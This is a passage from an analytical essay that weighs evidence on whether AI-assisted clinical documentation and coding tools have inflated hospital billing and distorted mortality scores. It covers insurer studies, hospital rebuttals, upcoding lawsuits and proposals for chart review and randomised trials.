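| Transfusions, same hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

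One Blue Cross insurer also audited a hospital system that was among the most extreme in the country. The system coded the anaemia in 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. The insurer's reviewers, working with its own obstetrician, found that less than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria.

### What the transfusions and the audit can show

In the hospitals where recorded anaemia grew fastest, the transfusion rate rose by half, from 0.8% to 1.2% of births, so Wennberg and colleagues are not quite right to describe it as flat there. These hospitals may have been seeing somewhat more serious bleeding. But anaemia diagnoses rose from 4% to 12.3% of births, and they would have reached only about 6% if they had grown in step with transfusions.

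The other 79 diagnoses weren't necessarily wrong. Doctors keep transfusions for more severe cases and often treat milder anaemia with iron and repeat blood tests, which insurers can't reliably find in a hospital claim. Under the coding rules, that care makes the anaemia reportable once the provider has diagnosed it. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a commentary from the documentation trade, notes that not all CDI departments review maternity cases, but those that do often see this diagnosis recorded, especially after caesarean sections. If a hospital's CDI staff began reviewing maternity cases in 2023, recorded diagnoses could have risen steeply without any AI.

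The published rates allow a rough calculation of the share of anaemic patients who were transfused, assuming that every woman who had a transfusion also had the diagnosis. At the fast-rising hospitals, that share fell from one in five in 2022 to one in ten by 2025. At the other hospitals it stayed at about one in seven. This suggests that the fast-rising hospitals at first coded only the worse cases, and by 2025 were coding milder cases than the other hospitals did. The fall from one in five to about one in seven looks like the correction of under-documentation. The further fall to one in ten could be inflation, or the other hospitals could still be missing mild cases.

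The audit is the study's strongest evidence of inflation because it involved reading the charts. For every 1,000 births, coded cases in the audited system rose from 29 to 235. If the audit sample was typical and 20% of the later cases were valid, 47 of the 235 were real and 188 were not. If all 29 original cases were also real, the system added 18 real cases and 188 that didn't meet the criteria.

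This was one audit of one system, which the insurer picked because it was an outlier. Wennberg and colleagues do not report how many charts the reviewers read, which criteria they applied or whether the hospital disputed the result. The insurer also had money at stake. The finding can't be extended to the other fast-rising hospitals, where anaemia reached 12.3% on average, roughly half the rate at the audited system.

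An accurate diagnosis can still be a poor reason for a higher payment. If a woman has mild anaemia and takes iron tablets, the anaemia belongs in her record, but it adds very little to the hospital's cost of caring for her. Insurers can fairly object to paying for a higher tier in that case, but their objection is about how the tiers work and doesn't show that the record is inflated.

### The link to AI

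The study has no data on which hospitals used AI. Wennberg and colleagues rely instead on timing, surveys, and vendor and hospital press releases announcing new products. In one survey from autumn 2024, 60% of the 43 non-profit respondents were testing or had deployed ambient scribes, and 45% were testing or had deployed automated coding software. None of this shows that the fast-rising hospitals had adopted more of these tools than the rest.

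The timing supports the AI explanation less than it first appears to. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before hospitals had adopted much AI. Yet by the last quarter of 2023, the complex share at the fast-rising hospitals had already risen from 46.8% to 54.2%, more than half of the total increase. Growth did not speed up afterwards. The share rose by 5.8 points from the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and by 3.7 points over the following year. Comparing the same quarter each year keeps winter illness from distorting the result. Older software, new CDI staff or a consultant could have started the rise, and AI could have helped to sustain it.

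Another problem is that the study sorts hospitals by growth, which guarantees that one group will show a lot of it. A hospital needed only 500 admissions over the three years to be included, or about 42 a quarter. With numbers that small, the complex share can easily differ by 10 points between two quarters by chance, so some small hospitals probably reached the top tenth through luck. But luck can't explain all of the group's growth, because its average climbed fairly steadily over 12 quarters, and chance would be more likely to produce a low start and a high finish with little trend in between.

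The fast risers also started with a lower complex share than the other hospitals, 4.4 points below them in 2022, and were 4.4 points above them in 2025. Their share rose 13 points, but a rise of 8.6 would have been enough to match the other hospitals' 2025 share. About two-thirds of the increase could therefore have been catching up, assuming that the other hospitals were coding correctly and that both groups had equally sick patients. Those assumptions favor the fast risers, but the study gives no reason to assume instead that their low starting share was accurate.

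Wennberg and colleagues conclude that the top tenth of hospitals drove much of the rise in complex coding, but their own figures suggest a smaller role. If all the hospitals were the same size, the top tenth would account for only about a quarter of the increase. The other hospitals had smaller increases, but there were nine times as many of them. Comparing only first quarters raises the top tenth's share to about a third. These hospitals may also be larger than average, which would raise their share further.

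The study is careful in places, stating that its analysis is not meant to judge clinical appropriateness or what providers intended. The association made a stronger claim in its press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...*, in which its vice president of clinical affairs, Razia Hashmi, says that the patterns "point to AI‑enabled coding". The association's member insurers pay these bills and would gain from tighter rules. Their interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring a cause from them, which is the weakest part of the study.

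### From $22 million to $942 million

The association has published several cost estimates, and they measure different things.

Wennberg and colleagues take the cost of all stays in 2024–2025 with the actual mix of complex and simple ones, and subtract what the same stays would have cost with the 2022–2023 mix. For example, if a complex stay costs $4,000 more than a simple one and the complex share of 1,000 stays rises by five percentage points, they attribute $200,000 to coding. The subtraction removes the effect of higher prices but not the effect of sicker patients, because a patient who arrives with a new and serious illness also raises the complex share.

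Using this approach, they estimate that coding intensity "without a corresponding increase in care" explains about 20% of the roughly 9% growth in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024, or nearly two percentage points. The claim about care goes further than the published evidence, since the study reports comparing codes with treatment for only one diagnosis, in maternity patients.

For that diagnosis alone, the study puts the extra spending at $22 million over the whole period. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's public summary, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives the same $22 million as the cost in one year, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. The March press release also gives a national figure of about $2.3 billion, made up of $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending that "may be tied" to AI-enabled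 coding. Most of that total comes from outpatient care, which the inpatient study did not examine.

In September 2026 the association released a new estimate that inpatient care had cost Blue Cross companies $942 million more over 2024 and 2025 than it would have at 2023 levels of intensity (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs, Blue Cross insurers say*, Reuters). Of this, $653 million came from more frequent billing for secondary conditions. The association's companies cover over 100 million people, so if the estimate applies to all of them, the extra cost is a little under $5 per person a year.

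The newer analysis also looks at major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, partial blockage of the intestine rose by 55% as a secondary diagnosis, and excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Hashmi told Reuters that treatment had not increased to match, giving the example of anaemia diagnoses, which rose without more transfusions. Extending the comparison beyond maternity makes the mismatch more convincing. But the percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a rise from 2% to 3.1% and a rise from 20% to 31% are both 55% increases. Transfusions are also an imperfect check on anaemia diagnoses after surgery, as they are after childbirth, because many patients with anaemia don't need blood.

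Hashmi asked why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge from the other (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). She allowed that there "may be an element of correct coding there", but thought upcoding (billing for more severe illness than the patient had) with the help of technology was more likely. A possible innocent explanation is that the two hospitals chose different gaps to query. The $942 million is best read as an estimate of what the change in coded severity cost insurers. The published figures don't show how much of it was for diagnoses that patients didn't have or, separately, how much of it AI caused.

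### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' main lobbying group, had already responded to the first round of claims in August. AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls them unsubstantiated and attributes the rise to older patients, more chronic disease and the movement of simpler cases to outpatient care. It also cites changes in coding guidelines and argues that AI tools make coding more accurate.

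The best of these explanations is that simpler cases have moved out of inpatient care. If a hospital starts sending its healthiest surgical patients home the same day, they drop out of the inpatient figures and the average remaining patient is sicker. The share of complex cases then rises even though no individual patient's coding has changed. A national trend like this could account for some of the 4.2-point rise at most hospitals.

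That explanation is much less useful for the maternity figures. Women still give birth in hospital, and neither ageing nor chronic disease is likely to have tripled the rate of anaemia after childbirth in three years at one group of hospitals while it barely changed elsewhere. AHA's point about guidelines is also weak, at least for inpatients, because it refers partly to the rules for evaluation and management codes, which set clinicians' fees for visits and don't affect a hospital stay's DRG.

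The American Hospital Association's main statistic is partly circular. Its fact sheet reports that hospitals' case-mix index rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024, and describes the index as a standard measure of how sick patients are. The index is the average diagnosis-related group (DRG) weight of a hospital's patients, and those weights depend on the coded diagnoses, so it could have risen by the same amount if patients had stayed equally sick and hospitals had coded them more heavily.

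AHA also accuses insurers of inconsistency, with some justification. Many insurers tell investors and the government that their members are getting sicker when that raises their own income, then dispute the same trend in hospitals' bills. The fact sheet cites an estimate from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. This damages the insurers' credibility, but it is not evidence about hospital coding, because insurers and hospitals could both be inflating records. AHA has its own obvious interest, since its members receive the disputed payments.

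Vendors and consultants mostly defend the rise as overdue. HFMA (2026) reports that an expert on the providers' side believes the March figures reflect more accurate documentation. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports that vendors insist their tools correct years of under-documentation.

If the vendors are right, the rise should eventually stop, because a hospital can't restore more missing diagnoses than its patients have. Becker's *UnitedHealthcare CEO* quotes the head of the insurer as saying that AI-driven growth in costs is real but "will get to saturation". A plateau wouldn't prove that the added codes were accurate, because inflation would also level off once a hospital had coded every borderline patient. What matters is whether the rate settles at the share of patients who have the condition.

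### Coding rose before generative AI

Hospitals were coding patients as sicker long before language models were used to review charts. In *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership*, Silverman and Skinner (2004) studied Medicare patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections between 1989 and 1996. The share that hospitals assigned to the most expensive DRG rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals, 23 points at for-profit hospitals, and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership. Patients' health is unlikely to have worsened so differently depending on who owned the hospital, so the incentive to earn more probably explains much of the increase.

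Wennberg and colleagues cite two later examples. A cohort study in *JAMA Network Open* found that hospitals used more DRGs with major complications between 2012 and 2016, and received higher payments, without a matching increase in the severity of patients' illnesses. The inspector general of the federal health department found a sustained shift towards the most expensive tiers in Medicare from 2014 to 2019. The report also found that the average top-tier stay was getting shorter, which would be unexpected if those patients were sicker, and that over half of top-tier stays qualified for that tier on a single diagnosis.

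Nursing homes provide a cleaner example of a sudden change in incentives. Until October 2019, Medicare paid them largely according to how much therapy they gave. It then began to pay according to patients' recorded conditions and needs. CMS had designed the new system to cost the same as the old one, but payments came out roughly 5% higher, and CMS later cut the rates by 4.6% to compensate. The pandemic began a few months after the change, which complicates the comparison, though CMS tried to allow for it. Nursing homes had treated similar patients before the change but had much less reason to record all their conditions.

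These earlier episodes are a reason not to assume that AI caused any recent rise. A fair estimate of AI's effect would subtract the growth that would have happened without it, and neither the March study nor the published account of the September study does this. The episodes also make inflation more plausible. If hospitals responded to payment incentives when people had to search every chart by hand, they will probably respond at least as much when software does it.

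### Ambient scribes

Ambient scribes can also lead to higher coding without a documentation query. Hashmi's association believes hospitals are using them to find secondary conditions. Vendor marketing is consistent with that belief, and Wennberg and colleagues cite one vendor that advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician.

A figure like that doesn't show whether the record became more accurate or more inflated, or even whether coding changed. A doctor who spends less time typing may see more patients, which has nothing to do with coding intensity. The doctor may also bill for a more complex visit because the note now describes everything that happened in it, and that added detail may be accurate. Or the doctor may sign a draft containing a diagnosis that the software inferred, which may inflate the record. To tell these apart, a study has to report the number of visits separately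 from the billing level and diagnoses for each visit.

The closest to a neutral view comes from a working group of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit organisation that evaluates digital health products. Axios reports that the insurers and providers in the group agreed that coding intensity had increased, particularly in 2025 as scribes spread. Their agreement carries some weight because insurers and providers usually disagree. But the institute acknowledged that there were not yet good data for 2025, so the agreement rests on members' experience in their own organisations. It also doesn't show whether the added diagnoses were correct.

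If the hospital keeps a scribe's recording, an auditor can check whether the doctor mentioned a diagnosis or discussed its treatment. A query that a doctor answers with a click usually leaves no such recording of the doctor's reasoning.

### Two lawsuits built on claims statistics

American courts have considered whether a hospital's unusual coding rates are enough to support an accusation of fraud. Integra Med Analytics, a company that searches Medicare claims for suspicious patterns, sued two hospital systems under the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

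In *Integra Med Analytics v. Providence Health & Services*, Integra compared Providence, a large hospital system in the western United States, with other hospitals that treated similar patients. Providence coded certain MCCs much more often, including respiratory failure, severe malnutrition and encephalopathy (a disorder of brain function). It had hired J.A. Thomas and Associates, a CDI consultancy, to improve its documentation. Integra argued that the excess was too large to have an innocent explanation and that the consultancy had trained doctors to use the higher-paying terms.

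A trial judge allowed part of the case to go ahead, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in March 2021. The judges held that the complaint had not ruled out the obvious alternative that Providence, with the consultancy's help, had become better than other hospitals at coding properly for Medicare payment. The higher rates were just as consistent with legal improvements in coding as with fraud. Hospitals hire such consultants to increase the number of diagnoses they capture.

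The Fifth Circuit had reached a similar result in 2020 in Integra's case against Baylor Scott & White Health, a Texas system. The court found the statistics equally consistent with Baylor being ahead of other hospitals in following CMS's guidance. When CMS introduced the current severity tiers in 2007, it told hospitals it saw nothing wrong with taking full advantage of coding opportunities to maximise payment, as long as the medical record supported the codes.

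Both courts decided only what an accuser must allege for a case to proceed. Neither found that the diagnoses were accurate, and both cases ended before anyone had to test the charts. Neither ruling is binding precedent.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about a consultancy also applies to a query tool, and therefore to much of the Blue Cross study. Software that correctly found missing diagnoses could also raise the share of complex stays from 46.8% to 59.8%. The study goes beyond comparing rates by including transfusion data and an audit. The audit addresses the alternative explanation most directly, because better coding can't account for diagnoses that don't meet clinical criteria.

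The standard is hard to meet from outside the hospital. An insurer or a whistleblower needs evidence from charts to get past the innocent explanation, but may need a lawsuit to get the charts. The government, which had Kaiser's internal documents, got much further in its case against Kaiser than Integra did in either of its own cases.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Some tests need only claims data. If hospitals are coding more specifically, unspecified codes should fall as specific ones rise. A hospital that used to code unspecified heart failure in 100 stays and now codes a specific type in 80 of them should have about 20 unspecified codes left and a total still near 100. If the total climbs to 150, greater specificity can't explain the extra 50.

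Another claims test looks at patients who already have an MCC, for whom adding respiratory failure doesn't increase the payment. If a hospital is trying to complete its records regardless of payment, the diagnosis should become more common among these patients too. If it becomes more common only where it changes the payment, queries are being chosen for revenue. The added diagnoses could still be accurate, because a tool that ranks its queries by revenue can find real omissions while ignoring those that don't affect payment.

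Reviewers need the charts to decide whether the diagnoses are true. They should see the findings without knowing whether the doctor had received a query or which answer pays more, and insurers and hospitals should agree on the criteria beforehand. For the anaemia dispute, the best evidence is the haemoglobin result, which measures the blood's capacity to carry oxygen and doesn't depend on what the doctor writes. If 12% of mothers had haemoglobin levels low enough to meet the criteria in both 2022 and 2025, the old rate of 4.0% was too low and the new one is about right. If only 5% did, most of the increase was inflation.

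The reviewers also have to read charts without the diagnosis. The Blue Cross audit covered only coded cases, so it could find false entries but not omissions. A hospital's own CDI review can easily have the opposite bias, toward finding omissions rather than false entries.

| What reviewers would check | Correcting under-documentation | More specific wording | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts from before the rise, without the code | Many patients had the condition | Many charts name it vaguely | Few patients had it |
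| Diagnoses added during the rise | Most meet the criteria | Most meet the criteria for the exact type | Many fail the criteria |
| Total patients with any version of the diagnosis | Rises towards the true number | Stays about the same | Can rise past the true number |

None of this would show that AI was responsible. To show that, researchers need to know when each hospital turned on each tool and compare it with hospitals that had not yet done so. If coding jumps soon after activation at many hospitals that adopted the tool at different times, a general trend is an unlikely explanation. But hospitals often hire CDI staff or retrain doctors at the same time, so a trial that turns the prompts off for randomly chosen patients would be more reliable.

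The two kinds of evidence work best together because random assignment would show how many codes the prompts add, and chart review would show how many of those codes are right. With 200 randomly chosen charts from each group, reviewers could estimate the share of unsupported diagnoses to within about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a hospital where 20% of diagnoses are valid from one where 80% are.

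## Quality scores built on the same record, and checks that do not depend on it

Added diagnoses can improve a hospital's mortality score as well as its income. A hospital that uses the score to judge its query software may therefore mistake fuller documentation for better care.

### Two ways to reach 0.80

The example hospital again has 1,000 patients, 50 expected deaths and 50 actual deaths, so its observed-to-expected ratio is 1.00. It turns on a query tool, and over the next year doctors add a serious secondary diagnosis to 250 charts that would otherwise have lacked it. Each addition raises the patient's predicted risk of death by five percentage points, which brings expected deaths to 62.5. Actual deaths that year are again 50, so the ratio falls to 0.80.

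| | Deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| More diagnoses, same care | 50 | 62.5 | 0.80 |
| Better care, same diagnoses | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |

The hospital would have reached the same score by preventing ten deaths. The change in the ratio is the product of two parts:

new ratio ÷ old ratio = (new deaths ÷ old deaths) × (old expected deaths ÷ new expected deaths)

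Better care and luck affect the first part, while sicker patients and fuller documentation affect the second. In the example, the first part is 1 and the second is 0.8. A hospital that looked only at the ratio would conclude that 12.5 more patients had survived than expected, and might credit the tool with saving them, even though the difference came from the tool's effect on the paperwork.

The new ratio may still be fairer than the old one, even though the hospital's care didn't improve between the two years. If the 250 patients really had the conditions, the old charts understated their risk, and the hospital was already doing better than 1.00.

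Recording more diagnoses can improve a hospital's quality scores even when every diagnosis is correct. Developers of risk models use records from many hospitals to estimate the risk associated with each diagnosis. If most hospitals record acute respiratory failure only in their sickest patients, the model will assign the code a high risk of death. A hospital that also records it, correctly, in milder cases gets credit for that same high risk in each of them. Refitting the model every year removes this advantage only if all hospitals add diagnoses at the same pace. Otherwise, the hospitals that add them fastest gain, and a hospital that changes nothing looks worse.

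Shine (2012), in *Risk-Adjusted Mortality*, argued that documentation and the severity of patients' illnesses affect the ratio of observed to expected deaths more than quality of care does. Shine also warned that a hospital with poor documentation might be tempted to lower its death count by turning away the very ill, which is a good reason to correct omissions. As a remedy, Shine proposed a spreadsheet for finding the secondary diagnoses that become more common as the risk of death rises. A query tool that used such a list would be equally good at finding dangerous conditions that doctors had left out and at raising the number of expected deaths.

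The ratio has fallen by this much in the United States. *Postpandemic Recovery of Case Mix Index and Risk-Adjusted Mortality in US Hospitals* (DeRienzo, Levine and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average at 715 hospitals went from 1.00 in late 2019 to 0.80 in early 2024. The researchers work for the American Hospital Association and Vizient, a company whose database hospitals use to compare their results. They interpret the fall as a return to the steady improvement of the years before the pandemic, and vaccines and better treatment of COVID-19 probably explain part of it. They used one version of the risk model throughout, so changes to the model can't have distorted the trend. But any growth in coding would have raised expected deaths, and they acknowledge that coding changes could bias the result. Because they report only the ratio, readers can't tell how much of the fall came from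 fewer deaths.

*Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* attributes a 24% improvement in the national mortality indicator to both fewer observed deaths and more expected deaths. The rise in expected deaths was partly an artefact of hospitals coding more secondary conditions.

### A cardiology service with a better index

In *Resident-Led Clinical Documentation Improvement in Cardiology*, Raut, Bajpai and Pamula (2026) describe a project at their rural teaching hospital in Pennsylvania to change the number of expected deaths in the ratio. The cardiology service had a mortality index of 1.40, or 40% more deaths than expected, although nobody had identified a problem with its care. A chart review found that doctors had written "heart failure exacerbation" without giving the type, and had not named kidney injuries that met standard laboratory criteria.

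From July to December 2025, the hospital trained its residents in the diagnoses that affect risk scores, had senior residents review notes, and worked with CDI specialists who sent queries. The project did not use AI. Raut and colleagues analysed 1,069 stays from before the project and 1,074 from after it began.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality index | 1.40 | 0.97 |
| Length-of-stay index | 0.91 | 0.85 |
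| Stays with a CC or MCC | 41% | 49% |
| Case-mix index | 1.89 | 1.83 |

The mortality index improved by 30.7%. Raut and colleagues write that this "resulted entirely from more accurate documentation", and that neither care nor actual mortality changed. Their evidence doesn't establish that, because they had no control group, used aggregate figures instead of auditing individual charts, and did not publish the observed and expected deaths. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the improvement only partly to documentation and acknowledge that other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

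If the model expected 30 deaths in the first period, an index of 1.40 means 42 patients died. If deaths stayed at 42 and documentation alone lowered the index to 0.97, expected deaths must have risen to about 43. The share of stays with a CC or MCC rose by eight percentage points, or about 86 patients. If those patients accounted for the whole increase in expected deaths, their predicted risk of death must have risen by an average of about 15 percentage points. That is a large increase, though some of the added expected deaths could have come from new diagnoses of dangerous conditions, such as cardiogenic shock, in patients who already had a CC.

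The index would also have reached 0.97 if expected deaths had stayed at 30 and 29 patients had died. With numbers this small, a drop from 42 deaths to 29 would happen by chance more than one time in ten. The monthly figures also seem noisy, since the index for July went from 1.72 one year to 0.75 the next. And the hospital chose cardiology partly because its index was high, so some improvement was likely even if nothing changed in care or documentation.

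Raut and colleagues take the stable case-mix index as a sign that the patients hadn't changed. But the index, which is the average DRG weight, fell slightly, when more CCs and MCCs should normally have raised it. The later patients may have come in for less serious conditions, or the new diagnoses may seldom have changed the DRG.

Some of the improvement probably came from correcting under-documentation, because the first chart review found real omissions. Nobody can say how much without checking a sample of the added diagnoses. Raut and colleagues suggest automated prompts as a way to maintain the gains. If the hospital adopts these prompts and judges them by the same index, it will have the same difficulty telling what effect they had.

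### What sepsis coding does to death rates

Secondary diagnoses affect how ill a patient appears. A diagnosis can also determine whether a quality score includes the patient, and errors in inclusion can do more damage.

*Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023) tested both problems at ten German hospitals. Trained physicians reviewed 10,334 charts from 2015 to 2017 and used fixed criteria to decide which patients had sepsis. Of the patients coded with severe sepsis, meaning sepsis with organ failure, 83% truly had it. But the codes identified only 34% of the patients who had it, and this share ranged from 11% to 59% across hospitals.

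The researchers then calculated each hospital's risk-adjusted death rate in three ways. The reference version took both the sepsis cases and the patients' other illnesses from the chart review. When they kept the same cases but took the other illnesses from the codes, the hospitals' results still correlated strongly with the reference (r = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When they also used the codes to select the sepsis cases, the correlation almost vanished (r = 0.09). With only ten hospitals, the second figure is imprecise, and the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.7. Even so, a patient could have learned very little from a hospital's official result about how well it treated sepsis.

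The correlation was 0.91 even though the codes missed about half the cases of a typical risk factor, which is reassuring about secondary diagnoses. It is weaker evidence about query software, because all ten hospitals had incomplete coding and none had a tool that added diagnoses selectively. If one hospital had turned on such a tool, its score could have improved sharply while the correlation across the group stayed high.

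Selecting patients by code affects the measured death rate because doctors and coders tend to record the worst cases. Among patients coded with severe sepsis, 42% died, compared with 28% of all patients who had it. Suppose a hospital codes 100 patients and 42 die. A query tool then finds another 100 true cases, all milder, of whom 14 die. The hospital's sepsis death rate drops from 42% to 28%, although no patient's care has changed. Queries could easily cause such a drop, because the German charts mentioned sepsis in only half of the severe cases, and patients whose charts mentioned it were about eight times as likely to get the code.

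Moving patients between groups can improve both groups' mortality scores at once. Suppose 30% of a hospital's sepsis patients die and 5% of its pneumonia patients do. If ten pneumonia patients, each with a 15% risk of death, are relabeled as sepsis patients because of queries, the average risk falls in both groups. Risk adjustment would correct some of this, but only as far as it captured how ill the ten patients were.

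*Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* (Rhee, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) followed the same process over nine years at two Boston hospitals. In patients with a suspected infection, it compared codes for organ failure with measurements and treatments, such as a rise in creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) or two days on a ventilator.

| | 2005 | 2013 |
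|---|---|---|
| Stays with an organ-failure code, per 10,000 | 575 | 885 |
| Stays with clinical signs of organ failure, per 10,000 | 896 | 952 |
| Deaths among coded patients | 17.9% | 14.7% |
| Deaths among patients with clinical signs | 14.1% | 13.8% |

Organ failure had become much more common and less deadly according to the codes, but the clinical signs showed little change in how often it occurred or how often patients died from it. The hospitals had corrected omissions while also applying a looser standard for assigning a code. The share of patients meeting the clinical definition of acute kidney failure who were coded for it rose from 59% in 2005 to 88% in 2013. Over the same period, the share of coded patients who met the definition fell from 65% to 42%, and the average rise in creatinine among coded patients became smaller.

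Respiratory failure followed the same pattern. More of the patients who spent at least two days on a ventilator were coded for it, but the share of coded patients who had spent that long on one fell from 81% to 71%. A patient can be in respiratory failure without a ventilator, so many of the other 29% may have had a correct diagnosis. But they were less ill than the patients who used to get the code, which is enough to distort a comparison over time.

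A change in England's coding rules had a similar effect within a year. In April 2017 the health service told coders to record sepsis as the main diagnosis more often. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* (Atkin, Pankhurst and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of admissions with sepsis as the main diagnosis rose from 71,400 to 179,760. The share of these patients who died fell from 17.8% to 16.8%, even though their coded comorbidities raised their median predicted risk of death from about 9.9% to 10.9%.

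Some hospitals had introduced sepsis programmes during the same period, and the national health service celebrated one with the line "Hundreds of lives saved through new tech to spot sepsis". Atkin and colleagues found no hospital whose improvement stood out from the national shift. A falling death rate was therefore poor evidence that the programmes had worked, though this doesn't prove that they failed.

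### When recoding made little difference

Another English study found that coding changes had hardly any effect. Imperial College London sends hospital trusts a letter when deaths in one group of patients are well above the expected number. A trust that receives one has an obvious motive to recheck its coding. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) studied 172 of these alerts and found that the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell by 61% on average over the following nine months.

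For heart attack and sepsis, the researchers also compared the data before and after the trusts revised them. Most trusts had made changes, but the ratio rose by only 1% to 5%. Across all the alerts, expected deaths stayed close to two a month in each patient group, while observed deaths fell from 3.8 a month just before the alert to about 2.2. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from fewer observed deaths. Cecil and colleagues doubt that the letters caused the fall, since much of it came too soon, and as many as one in five alerts may have been due to chance.

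This is good evidence that hospitals under pressure don't always change their coding to improve a bad score. It applies less well to query software. The coding check covered only 27 alerts, and the trusts were revising old data, whereas a query tool works on every new chart. The English model also adjusted for secondary diagnoses using an index made up mostly of chronic illnesses, so adding acute respiratory failure would probably not have changed the adjustment. How much a tool can change a score depends heavily on which diagnoses the risk model counts.

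### Checks beyond the tool's reach

To find out whether a tool has made the record more accurate or improved care, a hospital needs evidence that the tool's queries can't affect.

Chart review against fixed criteria is the most direct check on accuracy, and the German study is a good model. Before the main review, two physicians at each hospital independently judged 40 random cases to test their agreement, which was close. They then read the charts in random order so that growing experience wouldn't bias the results. The researchers hid the billing codes but couldn't hide codes that appeared in the charts.

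A query tool makes that last problem worse. Once the pneumonia patient's doctor has accepted the suggestion, "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" is in the note, and a reviewer who reads it may look for reasons to agree. It would be better to give reviewers the saturations, breathing rates, blood gases and oxygen orders, with the queries and diagnoses removed. The criteria also have to stay the same from year to year, or the reviewers may relax their standards along with everyone else. The main drawback is the effort. The German review took more than two years, and Schwarzkopf and colleagues consider the method too burdensome for continuous monitoring, so a hospital would have to work from samples.

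Laboratory values and outcomes are easier to collect because software can count them without reading diagnoses. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is developing a sepsis score on this basis. CDC's *Adult Community-Onset (CO) Sepsis Standardized Mortality Ratio (SMR)* uses an algorithm to find cases from clinical data in the record, so a hospital can't change which patients count just by documenting sepsis more often. The measure counts discharges to hospice along with deaths, so a hospital can't improve its score by sending dying patients there.

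A tool can still affect these measures somewhat, because a prompt can lead a doctor to order more tests, and more tests find more abnormal results. In a Chinese trial of kidney-injury alerts, doctors repeated the creatinine test within two days for 92.5% of patients when the software sent an alert and 75.0% when it didn't. Strict thresholds such as two days on a ventilator also miss milder cases, which are the ones in dispute.

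A third approach is to calculate expected deaths from information that existed before the first prompt. Medicare's hybrid hospital-wide mortality measure partly does this. According to HL7's *dQM QICore Content Implementation Guide*, hospitals submit each patient's first vital signs and basic laboratory results, which CMS combines with claims to adjust for risk. In the running example, the triage nurse recorded the saturation of 88% at 14:10, almost an hour before the software generated its prompt. The low reading can raise the patient's predicted risk, and the normal breathing rate can lower it, whatever diagnosis the doctor later records.

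The hybrid measure still includes claims, so added diagnoses can affect it. Its clinical data can also be incomplete. Starting with payments for fiscal year 2028, hospitals need to submit these data for only 70% of discharges, and each submission can lack up to two laboratory results and two vital signs (Quality Reporting Center, *Hospital IQR Program*, 2026). If the missing patients differ from the rest, the adjustment will be inaccurate.

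A hospital could calculate the ratio twice, once with the usual model and once with a model that uses only age and the first measurements. If the usual ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.80 after the tool's launch and the second stayed at 1.00, changed documentation would be the likely reason for the drop. The second model would not account for cancer or other illnesses that don't show up in the first blood tests. The hospital could add diagnoses recorded before it bought the tool, but these become outdated, and the hospital would have none for new patients.

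### Randomly withholding queries

None of these checks shows what the record would have contained without the tool. To find out, the hospital has to withhold some randomly chosen queries from the doctor.

Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, tested prompts to complete the problem list. At four American health systems, software looked for 12 heart, lung and blood conditions that the list appeared to lack. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians either to see the prompts or to have them logged but not displayed. Clinicians who saw the prompts added 22.1% of the missing conditions, while those who didn't added 2.3%. About a tenth of the accepted suggestions would therefore probably have entered the record anyway.

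Quality of care was no better with the prompts at the one site where the researchers measured it. The trial concerned problem lists rather than billing codes. The researchers had tested their rules against charts beforehand, but they didn't check whether each added condition was correct. The trial shows that the method works on a large scale, with nearly 600,000 missing conditions across the two groups.

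The Chinese trial mentioned above shows why such a study matters for mortality scores. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) randomly sent or withheld alerts about 2,208 hospital patients whose creatinine indicated a kidney injury. The discharge record listed the injury for 49.9% of patients in the alert group and 27.3% in the group without alerts. In the alert group, 19.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 17.7% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The alerts added about 226 recorded diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If each diagnosis raised a patient's predicted risk of death by five percentage points, expected deaths per 1,000 would rise by about 11, and the alerts would seem to have saved lives even though the trial found no sign that they did.

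#### The design

A trial of a query tool could randomise queries, hospital stays, doctors or whole wards. Single queries are a poor choice because the answer to one may affect the next. Randomising doctors worked well in Wright and colleagues' trial, but a hospital patient often has several doctors. It is simpler to randomise stays at admission, so that the software shows all of its queries for some patients and none for others.

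Randomising stays can make the tool's effect look smaller than it is, because doctors learn from queries and may start adding the same diagnoses for patients without queries. To measure this, the hospital could also turn off queries on a few randomly chosen wards. If doctors recorded more diagnoses for patients without queries on wards where some stays still had them than on wards with none, the difference would be an estimate of the learning.

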